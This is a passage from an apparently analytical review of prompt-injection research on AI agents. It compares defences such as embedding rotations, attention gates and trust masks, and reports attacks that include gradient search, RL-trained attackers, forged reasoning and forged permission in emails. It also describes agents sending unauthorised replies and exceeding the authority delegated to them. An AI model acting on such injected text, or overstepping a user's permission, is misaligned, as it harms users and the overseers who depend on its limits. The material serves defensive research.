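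A developer can fix η by adding imitation tags to the training data, but there may be other cues that nobody has thought to put in conflict with the real tag. Edelman and colleagues accept that future training could entirely solve the attacks they studied, though they consider adding such cases one by one a brittle remedy. The experiments by Ye and colleagues show that several models don't reliably distinguish privileged text from untrusted text, after training that gave them little reason to learn to do so. They don't support the stronger claim in Willison (2026), a short note named after their paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, that the results confirm models can't make this distinction.

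Training against an attacker that learns can reveal cues that developers overlook. OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered forged reasoning on its own, and the version of this attack that broke GPT-5.1 almost every time rarely works on GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean that GPT-5.6 is better at tracking roles, or that it has learned to recognise forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspect that leading closed models in general do the latter, by discounting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. A lower success rate fits both explanations, so telling them apart would require putting the same words under different tags, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

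## Would a built-in marker of trust solve the problem?

Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by building a marker of each text's source into the network, instead of leaving training to discover it. If the architecture causes prompt injection, such a change should help more than training alone. Since 2024, several groups have tried this by altering the embeddings, the hidden states or the attention. Their changes usually lower attack success rates, sometimes by a lot, but no group has shown that its design stops every attack while leaving the model free to use what it reads.

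All of these designs rely on the surrounding software to label each token with its source. The most informative tests compare a model that has the new component with one trained the same way without it, because otherwise the improvement might come from the training.

### Marking the embeddings

The simplest proposal is in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The model learns four extra vectors, one each for the system, the user, outside data and its own output, and adds the matching vector to every token's embedding. As a result, "send" in an email starts out with a different embedding from "send" in the user's request. The team worried that the influence of role tags, which appear only where a stretch of text begins, would fade over a long document.

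They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with and without the vectors, once on ordinary examples and once on examples that included planted instructions. The comparison model used special tokens to separate instructions from data. This table gives the average success rate of four static attacks, placed differently from those in the training data:

| Training examples | Special tokens only | With source vectors |
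|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Including planted instructions | 17.1% | 9.7% |

The vectors helped with both kinds of training, but the planted instructions helped more. They cut the attack success rate by 32 percentage points without any change to the architecture, while the vectors alone cut it by 10. Wu and colleagues concede that their method offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks. They tested it only on single-turn conversations, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

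*ASIDE* uses a rotation in place of a learned vector. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that "send" was (3, 1). In the user's request, the model would use (3, 1) as usual. In an email, it would turn the vector by 90 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. A real embedding has thousands of numbers, so the software splits them into pairs and rotates each pair. The rotation is fixed, so it adds nothing for the model to learn, and data tokens keep the same geometric relations to one another.

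The team fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none containing an attack. They gave the unrotated versions special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining those tokens. The separation score described earlier measures how often a model ignores harmless stray questions in its data. Rotation raised that score by 12 to 44 percentage points. It also lowered the average success rate of injections in all four sets of static attacks, for example from 14.7% to 4.9% in one and from 45.6% to 28.1% in another.

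These gains came without any training on attacks, so they are good evidence that structure matters. But they were very uneven. In the set where the average fell to 28.1%, the rate for Mistral 7B dropped from 33.4% to 9.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B's only went from 43.3% to 41.3%. In another set, attacks on Llama 2 7B became slightly more successful. Versions the team trained with Wu and colleagues' source vectors did hardly better on average than the unmodified models, so the benefit of those vectors seems to depend on the details of training.

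A further experiment showed that the rotation itself was protecting the models. The team took a trained *ASIDE* model, gave the planted questions their unrotated embeddings, and changed nothing else. The model then answered almost twice as many of them.

### Renewing the marker at every layer

A marker added to the embeddings may weaken as the layers above transform them. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a new source vector at every layer. If $x_{ij}$ is the hidden state of token *i* entering layer *j*, and $k_i$ is the token's trust level, the layer receives

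$$x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+S_j[k_i]$$

where $S_j$ is that layer's own small table of learned vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B with three levels of trust, the tables add about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

They gave three models the same training with special tokens only, with a source vector at the input, and with vectors at every layer. Static attacks could not separate the designs, since none worked more than 1% of the time on any of them. The designs differed only under GCG, the gradient-based attack discussed earlier, which is adaptive because it uses the defended model's own gradients. These are its success rates after preference training of the SecAlign kind:

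| Model | Special tokens only | Vector at the input | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Repeating the marker helped every model. The training method also mattered. With special tokens only and ordinary supervised training, GCG succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 77% of the time. Switching to preference training lowered that to 13%, even though the attack ran for four times as many steps. Keeping supervised training but adding vectors at every layer lowered the rate from 77% to 11.3%. For the smallest model, the architecture made much more difference than the training method.

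These rates may all be too low, because GCG has since turned out to be a poor search method. Kariyappa and Suh say their design gives no formal guarantee, so stronger attacks might still succeed.

### Turning down attention to untrusted text

The designs so far give the network information about provenance and leave the attention mechanism as it was. The Provenance-Aware Transformer, which Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) describe in *Origin Is All You Need*, also changes how much attention untrusted text receives. It gives each token one of four labels: 0 for the operator, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text. It adds a source vector to the embedding, with a learned scale to keep the vector from being swamped. Then it changes the attention scores:

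$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+B_{r_i r_j}$$

The first term is the usual score that position *i* gives to position *j*. The second comes from a table that has one entry for each pair of labels and is shared by all layers and heads. Before training against injection begins, the team sets a large negative entry for each pair in which the user's text or the model's own output would attend to untrusted text. For example, an entry of −10 would reduce an untrusted token's weight, relative to a trusted token's, by a factor of about 22,000.

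They trained four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first used 105,000 general examples to get the model accustomed to the new components, and the second used 60,200 examples, of which about 24,000 contained a planted instruction. They then tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of static attacks unlike those in training:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
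|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, no structural change | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report the bottom row as 0.00% throughout, although their more detailed results give 0.03% for PI-Attack. Comparison with the row above shows that the structure added little for this model, because training had already prevented most successful attacks. The DataSentinel percentages fit a set of 58 planted instructions, so the 8.6% probably represents five successful attacks. The structure helped Mistral 7B more, cutting the PI-Attack success rate from the 17.8% left by the same training to 0.03%.

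The team also tried two adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B, both with full access to the model's weights. GCG succeeded 50.7% of the time with no defence, 3.2% after the training alone and 1.4% with the structural change. Neural Exec succeeded 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6% of the time in the same three conditions, though the paper's text gives 0.87% for the last figure. Neither attack is designed to redirect the model's attention, as the attack that broke SecAlign was, and doing so would be a more natural way to attack this design.

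A bigger problem is how the team labelled the text. In the second-stage training examples, only the planted instruction is labelled untrusted, while the document around it counts as trusted. An email program can't do this without first finding the injection, so it would have to label the whole email untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model would then suppress the useful parts of the email along with the attack. If only the attack is labelled untrusted in a test, a program that deleted all untrusted text would also score 0%. The team measured usefulness on ordinary requests, which don't depend on untrusted text.

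In *Heads of Security* (2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues tried to suppress untrusted text more selectively by giving every attention head its own gates. These are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the head's attention to each kind of source. Suppose a head scores the user's request and a planted instruction equally. A gate of 0.01 on untrusted text would put 99% of that head's attention on the request. Other heads can keep their gates open and read the email as before. They hope training will close the gates on heads that help the model follow instructions and leave them open on heads that carry facts.

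They trained the gates on the same kind of preference pairs as Meta-SecAlign and changed nothing else in the model. Against gpt-oss-20b, static attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents with tools, never worked, with or without a defence. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning did much better:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign training | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
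| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Each figure is for the most successful of several attackers. The best attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 36%. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a structural change can beat training on similar data. The gated models could still use the untrusted text in agent tasks about as well as the SecAlign versions.

However, the 10% figure may make the gates look more effective than they are. The attacker trained directly on the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, so it had few successes to learn from and ended up weaker than one trained on the SecAlign version. Shilov and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds improving a gradient-based attack specifically against the gates. With access to the weights, this attack succeeded on half the examples from two benchmarks, though it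 needed roughly three times as much computing power as it did against the other versions of the model.

### Why an unforgeable label isn't a limit

An attacker can't forge a built-in marker of where text came from, as long as the software assigns the labels correctly. But the model's weights still determine what effect the marker has. In the two-number example, "send" was (3, 1) as an instruction and (−1, 3) as data. Suppose a later part of the network calculates how far to treat a word as a command by multiplying the word's two numbers by learned weights and adding the results. With weights of 1 and 0, the instruction scores 3 and the data scores −1, so the network can easily treat them differently. With weights of 1 and 2, both score 5, so the rotation doesn't change the score.

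Training has to produce weights of the first kind and avoid the second, for every decision that matters and for text the model has never seen. The marker makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it. With the marker, the early layers don't have to infer the source from a distant role tag, and training has a stronger signal to set against the misleading style cues behind role confusion.

*ASIDE* reports that a simple probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the rotated embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B, and that in later layers it still did better on this version than on the others. Yet one set of static attacks still worked on the same model 41.3% of the time. Among tokens in questions planted in the data, 39% activated a hidden-state direction associated with instructions without the rotation, and 15% did with it. So the model still sometimes processed data as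 an instruction, even though information about its provenance was available.

The Provenance-Aware Transformer gives a similar result. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the attention table in the trained Llama model but kept the source vectors, attacks succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model. The vectors alone gave no useful protection. This doesn't prove that they can't, because the model had trained with the table on and may not have needed to learn to use them.

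Pant and colleagues claim that *ASIDE* escapes their inseparability theorem because it provides exactly the kind of separation the theorem requires. They say this separation needs a marker that users can't write, that survives through all layers, and that attention can't modify. *ASIDE* clearly meets only the first condition. It rotates the embeddings once, and nothing in the architecture forces later layers to preserve the difference.

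The rotation removes one step of the theorem's proof, since trusted and untrusted tokens no longer have the same embeddings. The other two steps still hold, because the model still attends to the emails and training still covers only some of the emails an attacker could write. Pant and colleagues raise a similar objection to position numbers, arguing that even perfect knowledge of where trusted text ends wouldn't stop untrusted text from influencing the output. They also cite older work on information flow, which found that labelling data as untrusted isn't enough without something to keep it away from privileged decisions. By that reasoning, the rotation in *ASIDE* isn't enough either.

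### What a hard mask would cost

A hard attention mask, like the causal mask, limits which tokens a model can attend to, regardless of its learned weights. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes a mask based on five levels of trust, with the operator at the top and web pages at the bottom. The software cryptographically signs each token's level so that any change can be detected. Gupta proves that if more trusted tokens never attend to less trusted ones, the hidden states of the more trusted tokens can't depend on the less trusted ones.

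The formula that Gupta gives for the mask blocks attention in the opposite direction, which stops less trusted positions from attending to more trusted ones. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the mask as written. Correcting the formula wouldn't protect the email assistant either. Under Gupta's rules, text that the model writes inherits the lowest trust level of anything it has read, so after reading the emails, the assistant writes its answer at their level. There are then three possibilities:

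- With the corrected mask, the answer can attend to everything, including the planted instruction. The theorem protects only the operator's and the user's text, which come before the emails and which the causal mask protects already.
- With the mask as written, the answer can't attend to the user's request, so the assistant has no way of knowing what to do with the emails.
- If the answer kept the user's trust level under the corrected mask, it couldn't attend to the emails, and the assistant couldn't summarise them.

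Gupta reports that none of 346 fixed attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B with the mask, compared with about half without it, but reports no tests with adaptive attacks. The mask needed no retraining, so the original model is the right baseline. On ten kinds of harmless task, 93.1% of the output tokens matched the original model's, though responses took about twice as long. These tasks included mathematics, translation and writing code, which are poor tests of whether a model can still use an untrusted document.

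A forum proposal, *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks*, suggests dividing the network itself, with one encoder for the trusted prompt and another, with its own weights, for the untrusted text. A decoder would write the answer, using some attention heads to read the prompt and others to read the untrusted text. Developers would then train the decoder to follow only instructions read by the first set of heads. The proposal includes no experiments.

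A separate encoder for untrusted text could still pass a planted instruction to the decoder, and training would still have to teach the decoder not to act on it. Pant and colleagues exempt separate encoders from their theorem only if the two sides interact through "explicitly constrained interfaces". For example, if the second encoder could pass on only "urgent" or "not urgent" for each email, a planted instruction could at worst cause a wrong classification. The assistant could then sort the legal correspondence safely, but it couldn't summarise it. Software outside the model can impose the same sort of limit without a new architecture.

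The proposal also considers reserving part of each hidden state to record the text's source. It concedes that this could only make the source label available to every layer, and would not ensure that the model never obeys the labelled text.

A source label covers a whole email and doesn't separate the planted instruction from the court date, so a mask or narrow interface strict enough to block the instruction also blocks the date. The gates in *Heads of Security* avoid this problem by letting the text through to some heads, but that means they can't guarantee that an instruction won't get through with it.

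### Obstacles in larger models

The largest model in any of these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. One obstacle to using markers in frontier models is that these models learn most of their abilities from web text that isn't labeled as instructions or data. *ASIDE* gives this as a reason not to learn separate embeddings for the two. Developers could give all pretraining text the same label, but the model couldn't learn what a label means if it never changed. The groups therefore added their markers to models after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues think their components could be part of a model from the start, but they lacked the computing power to try this.

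Adding a marker to a trained model can damage what it has already learned. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the general stage of training, the resulting Llama's answers beat the original's in only 28.7% of comparisons judged by another model, compared with 48.8% after both stages. Shilov and colleagues added the *ASIDE* rotation to gpt-oss-20b and retrained all its parameters, but the resulting model completed only 10% of the legitimate tasks in AgentDojo. They suspect that narrow training examples caused much of the damage to the models they retrained. A company could use better examples, but it might have to repeat much of the expensive training that turns a language model into a capable agent.

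Llama 3.3 70B needed only 46,080 gates, compared with 349 million trained parameters for SecAlign. The gated model also kept nearly all of its ability on a set of hard questions that came with worked examples, scoring 54.8% against the original model's 56.3%, while the SecAlign version fell to 16.1%. If results like these hold for larger models, the burden of retraining will be a weak objection to this design.

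Real assistants also need more than two levels of trust. The email assistant might have to distinguish its operator, its user, the user's lawyer, the other side and an unknown sender. *ASIDE* could use a different rotation for each level, but leaves that to future work. Two levels make one pair that can conflict, four make six and ten make 45, and training would have to cover every pair. Gupta's mask does not protect against one source attacking another at the same level, such as one stranger's email changing how the assistant handles a second stranger's.

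The model's own writing is especially hard to label. *Heads of Security* normally treats it as trusted, which makes sense for the model's plans. But if the assistant copies a planted instruction into its notes, the copy is labelled trusted too. Gupta's inheritance rule prevents this, but once the assistant reads one untrusted email, the rule marks everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, including its plan for carrying out the user's request.

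## Would a perfect boundary between instructions and data be enough?

Even if a later design solved these problems and a model obeyed only people entitled to give it instructions, an assistant built on that model would still have to decide what to believe. Suppose it receives an email saying that the department head has approved a travel refund. The email contains no instruction to ignore, but the assistant should pay the refund only if the approval is real.

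Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that work on separating instructions from data addresses a shrinking share of the attacks agents will face. They attribute part of the problem to the job itself, because people want agents to act on information from strangers, who can lie to an agent whatever its network architecture.

### False facts instead of orders

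Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, have the same limit. They stop a customer's name from running as a command, but the database will still store a false name. That limit is acceptable for a query, which isn't meant to check names, but it matters more for an email assistant, which has to act on what it reads.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the resulting weakness judgement manipulation. For example, an agent that reviews scientific papers has to read them, and an author can write a paper to sway the verdict without giving the agent any orders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that bad data can end up in a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. The agent might make a payment the user wanted, but for the wrong amount.

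In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 90 cases in which an attacker tries to corrupt the user's own task. In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer wants $1,074.99. In some versions the buyer's evidence contains only a request for the higher sum, in others it contains an invented refund policy, and in others it contains a statement that the higher sum is the authorised total.

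Averaged over five models, direct requests succeeded 15.0% of the time, invented rules 21.2% and false statements about the current situation 18.6%. A defence that detects and removes planted text cut the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, but that of false statements only to 12.1%. In every case the agent could have looked up the right answer, so a better model could in principle resist all of these attacks. Without defences, the overall success rate already varied from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

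Attackers can also lie about the data itself, such as who sent an email. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, made agents mistake an attacker's text for details supplied by a trusted tool. Against defended agents, this worked up to 50% of the time, while planted instructions worked at most 0.7% of the time. A single boundary between instructions and data would not stop this attack, since the sender's name and the body of the email are both data. Finer labels might help, because the mail software has a record of who sent the message.

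Whether any of this counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. The usual definition requires the model to act on somebody else's instructions, and a false refund policy contains none. Zhang and colleagues instead ask whether a text tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. By that test, the buyer who invents a policy is committing prompt injection. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

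### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum, to say when an agent's action is appropriate. The theory holds that whether someone may pass on information depends on the norms of the setting as well as on what the information is. For example, a lawyer may send a client's letters to a colleague working on the case, but not to the other side.

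The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosures to any action an agent might take:

| Parameter | Question | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | The colleague who travelled, or someone posing as that colleague |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever owns the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The department that pays |
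| Information type | What would the agent disclose or do? | Make a payment |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The department head's approval |

Many familiar attacks supply a false value for one of these. An email that imitates the operator's role tag gives a false sender, and a forged approval gives a false transmission principle. A perfect role tag would settle only part of the first row. It would show that the text arrived through the mail tool, but not whether the colleague wrote it or whether the department head agreed.

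Even if the assistant gets all five right, it must still judge whether the action is legitimate. A real client might write that an important account will be lost unless somebody confirms a meeting today. Confirming may serve the user well if that is true, but the same argument is an attack if the client is exaggerating.

The wording of a request isn't enough to settle such questions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible innocent version of each of the 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for web agents. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address looks like theft, but a user who has hired an agency to apply for a visa might ask for that. Siu and colleagues are more hopeful than Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian because they think an agent can tell the two versions apart from context, such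 as who issued the command and for what task. This works if the agent has access to that context.

### Two situations with the same evidence

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's formal argument concerns cases where the agent lacks the context it needs. Let $w^+$ be the situation in which the department head approved the refund, and $w^-$ the one in which an attacker invented the approval. Let $O(w)$ be everything the agent can observe in situation *w*, including its memory, the earlier conversation and the results of any checks. Now suppose that

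$$O(w^+)=O(w^-)$$

The agent has the same evidence in both situations, so it must pay with the same probability *q* in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *q*, and the legitimate request fails with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates always add up to one:

$$q+(1-q)=1$$

An agent that never pays refuses every genuine claim of this kind. One that pays 10% of the time refuses 90% of them and falls for 10% of the attacks. Whatever the probability of paying, *q*, at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. Training can change *q*, but it can't make both errors rare. The proof doesn't depend on the agent being a transformer, so it applies equally to a finance clerk who reads the same email.

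Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that the theorem doesn't prove such pairs exist in every deployment. If the agent can look up approvals in the company's finance system, its evidence differs between the two situations and the theorem no longer applies to them. A corollary is that every policy will face the trade-off somewhere if every available method of checking leaves at least one such pair. They support this condition with an informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts while each method of checking covers only some.

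This is plausible for an agent that must handle anything without help, but most operators only need to check claims that would justify a harmful action. For example, a company could pay refunds only on approvals recorded in its own system. Its agent would then turn down a colleague whose department head had approved a refund over lunch, but usually this would only delay the refund until the department head recorded the approval. Under the theorem, that delay counts as a failure, just as never paying the refund would.

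### When training against injection backfires

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well current models use the evidence they do have. They generated 4,200 pairs of work emails, each pair differing in a single clause. One version claimed the assistant already had permission to reply, for example under a company policy, while the other said only that a reply from the assistant would be fine. They gave each email to an assistant whose user had asked it either to write a summary or to send replies. An assistant asked only for a summary should never send anything.

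They first checked whether two detectors made by Meta could tell the versions apart. Given one email of each kind, a detector should give the one with the false claim of permission the higher score. One detector did so 43% of the time and the other 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors were at a disadvantage because they saw only the email, so they couldn't check whether the user had given permission.

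The assistants did badly too. This table shows how often two of them sent a reply:

| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, false claim of permission | Replies requested, either email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97–98% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | over 99% |

SecAlign-70B is Meta-SecAlign, whose training against injection should have made unauthorised replies rarer than in the original Llama. They became much more common instead.

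The false claim of permission made little difference to either model, adding only three or four percentage points. Most of the failures were replies that the models would have sent without it. The system prompt may have contributed, since it allowed the assistant to send email whenever this was "appropriate" and told it not to ask the user first. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign was trained for a simpler situation, without conditional permissions. The training may also have made the model more likely to use tools in general, which would fit its large gain on legitimate AgentDojo tasks.

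A second test used 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge. The assistant had to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent a reply, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. SecAlign may have flagged fewer because the preferred answers in its training never mention the planted text. Developers could instead train it to prefer answers that complete the task and also report the injection.

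### Forged permission

The unoptimised emails rarely worked on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a sample of 150 scenarios where the user hadn't authorised any replies, it sent one in a single scenario (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails. After each failure, a judge explained what had gone wrong and the attacker tried again, up to 15 times in each of three runs. This succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Without further changes, the best emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 89.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time.

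The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. Sonnet 4.6 treated a sender's claim to have the user's permission as suspicious, but it often accepted the same permission when it appeared to be in the user's own words.

This shows how easily current models can be misled, but it only weakly supports the impossibility argument. The forged message was part of an outsider's email, so accurate provenance labels would have marked it as the outsider's text. A search of the user's sent mail would have shown whether the user ever wrote it. The attack exploited the model's failure to respect the boundary between instructions and data, so a perfect boundary might have stopped it.

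Another set of attacks comes closer to those that would still be possible with a perfect boundary. The attacker was not allowed to invent permissions and had to rely on arguments, such as that silence would harm the user. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as illustrative because the attacker kept inventing permissions anyway.

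In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found similar differences between models. They excluded fake system messages and commands to override instructions, and tested only the kind of persuasion that phishing emails use on people. Six email agents caught every phishing message in a sample from older public collections. The researchers then used feedback from each agent to improve the phishing emails aimed at it. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 missed many of the improved emails and often carried out the requests in them, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained fairly stable. A limit common to all language models can't explain this gap, though nobody has shown that training does.

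### Permission that spreads

An assistant can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a user let an assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, such as producing financial reports. The colleague then asked for something outside that permission, such as approving an expense. The correct response was to check with the user.

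Three leading models carried out the unauthorised request about a third of the time when they had no earlier requests to learn from, and less often after handling one to ten routine requests from the same colleague. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, from 29.9% to 7.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 32.2% to 24.2% and GPT-5.4 from 36.2% to 24.5%. All three still carried out more than 90% of the permitted requests, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to act. However, an attacker who can shape the early history may be able to change what looks routine.

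Another 100 scenarios put a permitted and an unauthorised request in the same email thread. For example, a paralegal asked a general counsel's assistant to update a case record and to tell an outside law firm that the company accepted its contract wording. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

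A label showing who sent the email wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because the same trusted colleague made both requests. One clear sentence from the user supplied the missing evidence and prevented nearly all of them, but users often delegate casually and don't think to include it.

### The price of ignoring untrusted text

A model can also resist injection by ignoring too much. If a translator leaves out a sentence because it looks like a command, the attack fails, but the translation is incomplete. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes ignoring such text from treating it as data. In one example, a model must list the universities in a document that contains a planted question, "What state is Stanford University in?" If the model answers "California", it has obeyed the question. If it includes Stanford in its list,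 it has treated the question as data, and if it leaves Stanford out, it has ignored the question.

Security here means the share of outputs that don't obey the planted text, and fidelity means the share that don't ignore it. None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences scored high on both across 1,168 examples. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. Its SecAlign version had 99.3% security but 71.0% fidelity.

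This comparison makes SecAlign look worse than it is, because an output that obeys the planted question doesn't count as ignoring it. The share of outputs that handled the question as data rose from 57.1% to 70.1% with SecAlign. SecAlign's training turned some hijacked answers into correct ones and others into omissions.

Further training recovered much of the lost fidelity. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model to prefer processing planted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, which they had left out of the training, the share of planted texts it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share it obeyed stayed at about 1%. At least for that model, much of the trade-off came from what developers had rewarded. But the planted texts were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker might exploit the model's greater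 tendency to process planted text.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence in SecAlign's favour. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With either of two filters that screen out suspicious text, every model tested completed at most 12% of the tasks. Meta-SecAlign completed 55%, compared with 10% for the Llama model it came from, so it evidently hadn't learned to disregard all third-party instructions. A static attack succeeded against it 9.0% of the time.

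Some passages will remain ambiguous even to a well-trained model, and what to do with them depends on the cost of each mistake. Let α be the probability that a passage is an attack, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of being hijacked and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of dropping something genuine. If those are the only two options, Hermon and colleagues show that dropping the passage is better when

$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}}+C_{\text{sec}}}$$

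For a translation service, losing a sentence might do nine times as much harm as a hijack, so it should keep anything with less than a 90% chance of being an attack. For the assistant that holds the lawyer's letters, a leak might do 99 times as much harm as an omission, which lowers the threshold to 1%. A developer who trains one model for both customers can't choose a threshold that suits them both. The value of α isn't fixed either, because attackers will send more of whatever gets through.

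### How people cope with the same problem

Employees face the same ambiguity, and some of them fall for fraud. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that was written as a routine follow-up about staff records and worked in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that spotting such an attack amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

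It models its solution on a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead the worker anyway, so it also uses software to cap refunds. OpenAI relies on training in a similar way. It says that safety training makes the agent refuse most of the attacks OpenAI sees on ChatGPT, and that it has other safeguards for the rest.

Schneier and Raghavan explain why their drive-through worker so rarely hands over the cash by describing three layers of defence: instincts about risk, social norms that help us judge whom to trust, and the procedures of the job. People also tend to stop when something feels wrong. A worker might ask the boss, whereas a language model usually proceeds without checking. Con artists get past these defences by building up a false context, sometimes over weeks. During the Depression, for example, gangs set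 up entire fake businesses. The forged email threads in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment use the same method but take little time or effort.

The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams and social engineering misleading, and the two differ in at least one important way. An attacker can practise on a model until an attack works and then use it on everyone who has that model, while a con artist can't rehearse on identical copies of a clerk. On the other hand, software can check every approval against the company's records, which few clerks have time to do.

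OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would. That seems reasonable for lies that a careful reader could catch or a quick search could expose. When the evidence is the same whether a message is true or false, a more intelligent model would do better only by finding more evidence.

### What this means for architecture and training

The theorem doesn't support the claim that transformers cause prompt injection. Any system that must act on claims it can't check has the same problem, including a person or a future network with flawless provenance labels. If false claims count as prompt injection, replacing the transformer wouldn't eliminate it. If they don't, a perfect boundary could eliminate prompt injection and still leave users exposed to fraud. Such a boundary would be well worth having, since it could stop the planted instructions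 and forged messages that fool current models.

RLHF is difficult here because raters may know no more than the model. If they see only the refund email, they can't tell whether the approval is real, so their preferences would teach the model their guess about how often to pay. More raters wouldn't help, because the email doesn't contain the information they need.

But raters can judge whether the assistant looked for the approval, noticed that it was missing, and asked before paying, and whether it stayed within what the user had allowed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend training on scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated, much like their own paired emails. SecAlign's training pairs didn't vary the user's permission in this way, so we can't infer much from its poor result there about what such training could achieve. A model trained to ask first might still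 be talked out of asking, and then only a check outside the model would stop the payment.

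## What can be guaranteed by limits outside the model?

Ordinary software can block a false refund even after an attacker has got the model to try to pay it. Researchers who think training can't give a guarantee usually turn to system-level defences like this. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that nobody can enforce a separation between instructions and data inside the model, so software has to enforce it outside. Their claim about what can't be done inside the model is disputable, but the case for outside limits doesn't depend on it, because a limit in ordinary code holds however badly the model behaves.

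### A plan fixed before reading

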